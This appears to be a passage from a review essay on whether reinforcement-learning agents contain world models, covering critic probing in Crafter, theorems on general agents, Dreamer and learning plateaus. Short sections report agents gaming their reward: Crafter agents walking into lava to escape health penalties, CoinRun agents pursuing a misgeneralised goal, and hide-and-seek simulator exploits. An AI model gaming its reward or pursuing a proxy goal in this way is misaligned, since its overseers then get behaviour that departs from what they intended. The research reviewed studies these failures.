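In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for a world model in the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode. Mining a diamond is one of the hardest, because the agent first has to make an iron pickaxe.

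The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and created four versions of each, with the diamond and the pickaxe each either present or absent. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking. In a similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%.

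Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, but a more modest explanation also fits. The critic may have learned that a diamond and a pickaxe together usually come just before a reward, without representing what the next state will look like. That is a rule of the game, but it can't be used to predict the consequences of other actions.

The method can also miss rules that the agent follows. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and the agent collected stone in every episode. Yet the critic typically gave a scene with stone a lower value if the agent had the pickaxe. A fuller inventory lowers the critic's estimate because it is a sign that the agent has already collected most of the available rewards, and this reduction was larger than the increase from being able to mine the stone.

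### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question mathematically. They prove that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of goals unless its policy contains a model of its environment. The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.
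- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice under the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

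√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveals it to within 0.1. Getting within 0.01 takes about 5,000 sub-goals.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must bet either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the 70%, even though the agent never states a probability.

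An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

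The theorem would seem to rule out a competent agent made only of habits, but there are several objections:

First, real agents may never satisfy the condition on δ. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state and goal falls short on some long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success depends only on that transition. For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.05, their bound on the error is about 0.025, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem. They check the estimate against the true probability, so the tester must already know that part of the environment.

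The assumptions of full observation and deterministic choices are also unrealistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, although the estimate is less accurate for an agent that chooses at random. The paper also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original statement requires. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that these proofs rely on querying the agent by changing its goal or task. An agent that has to infer its task from experience would have to carry the information in its memory.

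A more serious limit here is that most agents with strategy shifts pursue a single reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) explains that an optimal policy for one reward contains only part of the information about its environment. In the corridor, "go on five times" is the best policy no matter where turning back leads, so the policy contains no information about those other places.

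Goldie, Richens and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show why more goals help. For each reward i, the value of an action satisfies

Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ(s,a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a)·Vᵢ(s′)

where Vᵢ(s′) is the value of the next state. The probabilities P are the same for every reward. With many possible next states, one reward gives one equation and leaves most of the probabilities undetermined, but enough different rewards give enough equations to solve for all of them. Goldie and colleagues extracted a model in this way from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to different positions. A new policy trained only in the extracted model did almost as well as possible on goals for the arm's speed, which the original agent had never practised.

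Finally, an agent may contain a model without using it, and Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with its model. A huge table listing the right action for every state and goal would also satisfy the theorem, although an agent using it would only look up answers. The theorem also can't show whether an agent acquired its model before, during or after a jump.

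### When behaviour misleads

An agent can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a maze game, agents similarly went to the corner where the cheese had been during training.

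Running to the coin and running to the end of the level earn the same return when the coin is at the end. A learning curve, even one with a sudden jump, therefore doesn't show which strategy the agent learned. The agents missed the coin much less often when it was somewhere else in a small share of the training levels, because the two strategies then earned different returns.

The agents that failed may still have had a world model. An agent could predict every jump correctly and still head for the wall, since a model of how things move doesn't determine what to aim for. If an agent fails after a change to its environment, the researcher has to find out whether its predictions were wrong or it was pursuing a different goal.

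Exploits of a simulator can look even more like insight. But a seeker can learn to ride on a box without its network representing why the box moves, because training reinforces the necessary movements whenever they lead to a reward. The hide-and-seek agents' weak transfer to a separate shelter-building task also suggests that a successful strategy need not reflect an understanding of the environment.

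An agent's behaviour can also understate what it has learned. Naderi and colleagues' agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. An agent that had learned that lava is fatal could still do this, because it loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost, and dying in lava ends the episode without that penalty. Just before 72% of these deaths, the critic's estimate was negative, so ending the episode was better than continuing by that estimate. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, stopped walking into lava and collected more diamonds.

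### Does prediction shorten plateaus?

A world model should help most after a rare success. In the five-decision corridor with every probability at 0.3, about one episode in 400 reaches the far end, and a policy gradient agent learns to turn back. An agent that stored the result of each step could plan the whole route after its first success and collect a reward of 10 in every later episode.

But a model can't reveal a reward the agent has never seen. In the corridor with forty decisions, planning makes no difference until the agent first reaches the end. The model can help the agent get there only if the agent seeks out places where the model's predictions are uncertain, as the better of the two agents in *SOMBRL* did.

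Dreamer is the best-known agent that learns an explicit model. Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe its third version in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It alternates between three tasks:

1. It acts in the environment and stores its experience.
2. It trains a world model to compress each observation into an internal state and to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and the action.
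3. It imagines short sequences of steps inside the model and uses them to train its policy and its estimates of future reward.

Getting a diamond in *Minecraft* takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues report that every Dreamer run found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations. Several strong agents without a world model got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

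This is good evidence that prediction helps, but it doesn't show that the model guided exploration. Dreamer explores mainly through an entropy bonus, and the game rewarded each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, which split one very long search into shorter ones. The model probably helped mainly by letting the agent learn more from each step. It learns from every observation, including those without a reward, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the training signal that came from reconstructing observations.

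Agents without a model may also learn to find diamonds if they have far more experience. Naderi and colleagues' PPO agent found diamonds in 0.7% of its Crafter episodes after 100 million steps and in 30.5% after 10 billion. Crafter is much simpler than *Minecraft*, so these figures don't measure how much experience a model saves. Reddy's analysis of maze learning predicts a similar effect, because rehearsing moves in a model made the wave of learning travel faster but didn't change its shape.

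A later version, Dreamer 4, avoided the exploration problem. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the agent learned to get diamonds entirely from recorded play. The people in those recordings had already made the discoveries, so the result shows what an agent can learn inside a model but not how it would find a diamond by itself.

A model doesn't have to be finished to be useful. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) took nine saved versions of one world model, from early training onwards, and trained a policy inside each. The following table gives the average returns for three of them. The "safest" policy is the one whose worst episode was least bad:

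| Version of the model | Policy with the best average | Safest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 178 | 141 |
| 100 | 223 | 65 |
| 280 | 218 | 191 |

The best average return barely changed after version 100 of the world model, but the safest policy improved greatly. With version 100, only 3 of 20 saved policies got through 100 test episodes without a catastrophic one. So a world model can keep improving in ways that matter while the best average return stays flat. These results come from a single training run of the model, so the exact numbers may not generalise.

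### Has anyone watched a model through a shift?

Several studies have measured what a network represents at different points in training, but none closely tracked a predictive model through a strategy shift.

Bush and colleagues saved their Sokoban agent every million steps for the first 50 million. For each saved version, they measured how well the probes could decode its plans and how many extra levels it solved when it had time to think. The two measures rose together, which fits the idea that the agent uses its plans. However, many abilities improve during training, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one causes the other. The researchers don't report a plateau or a sudden change of strategy in this period.

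In ForageWorld, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly, and its position could be decoded more accurately later in training. The decoding comparison included agents from before the change, apparently after about half the training it took to reach the change, but it is too coarse to show whether decoding improved before, during or after the change.

Naderi and colleagues repeated their tests at many points in training. The critic's rankings were noisy before the agent first reached an achievement and became more accurate once the agent reached it regularly. It looks as if the agent gained new knowledge and new behaviour together, but the method could not easily have shown anything else. The critic learns only from rewards, so nothing trains it to value a diamond before the agent has collected one. Even if another part of the network already represented how pickaxes work, this test would miss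 it. The study also followed only one training run.

The reported success rates don't establish a strategy shift either. The agent mined iron in 0.9% of episodes after 10 million steps and in 76.5% after 100 million, so the rise may have lasted much longer than the plateau before it.

*Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an early warning based on the temporal-difference error, the gap between an agent's estimate of future reward and a revised estimate one step later. In its experiments, this signal continued after the agent's behaviour had settled, which showed that the agent was still learning. The paper also claims that the signal can reveal internal changes before behaviour changes. In Reddy's maze, it would show value estimates spreading back from the goal long before the agent took direct routes. But because it measures changes in expected reward, it can't distinguish a new world model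 from better value estimates.

Sometimes the data can explain a jump without reference to a world model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models in an artificial world and observed sudden transitions. Whether a model learned a new action depended on how many groups of attempts included a success with that action, and the threshold in that setting was about 35 groups. The researchers didn't examine the networks' internal activity, so the jump could have involved new knowledge, existing knowledge the model had begun to use, or a habit.

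Hide-and-seek would be a good environment to study more closely, because its shifts in strategy are large and easy to recognise. Researchers could save frequent copies of the seekers' network around the time the seekers start using ramps, and test whether a probe can predict from the earlier copies where a moved ramp would let an agent cross. They could then alter that prediction and see whether the seekers push the ramp somewhere else.
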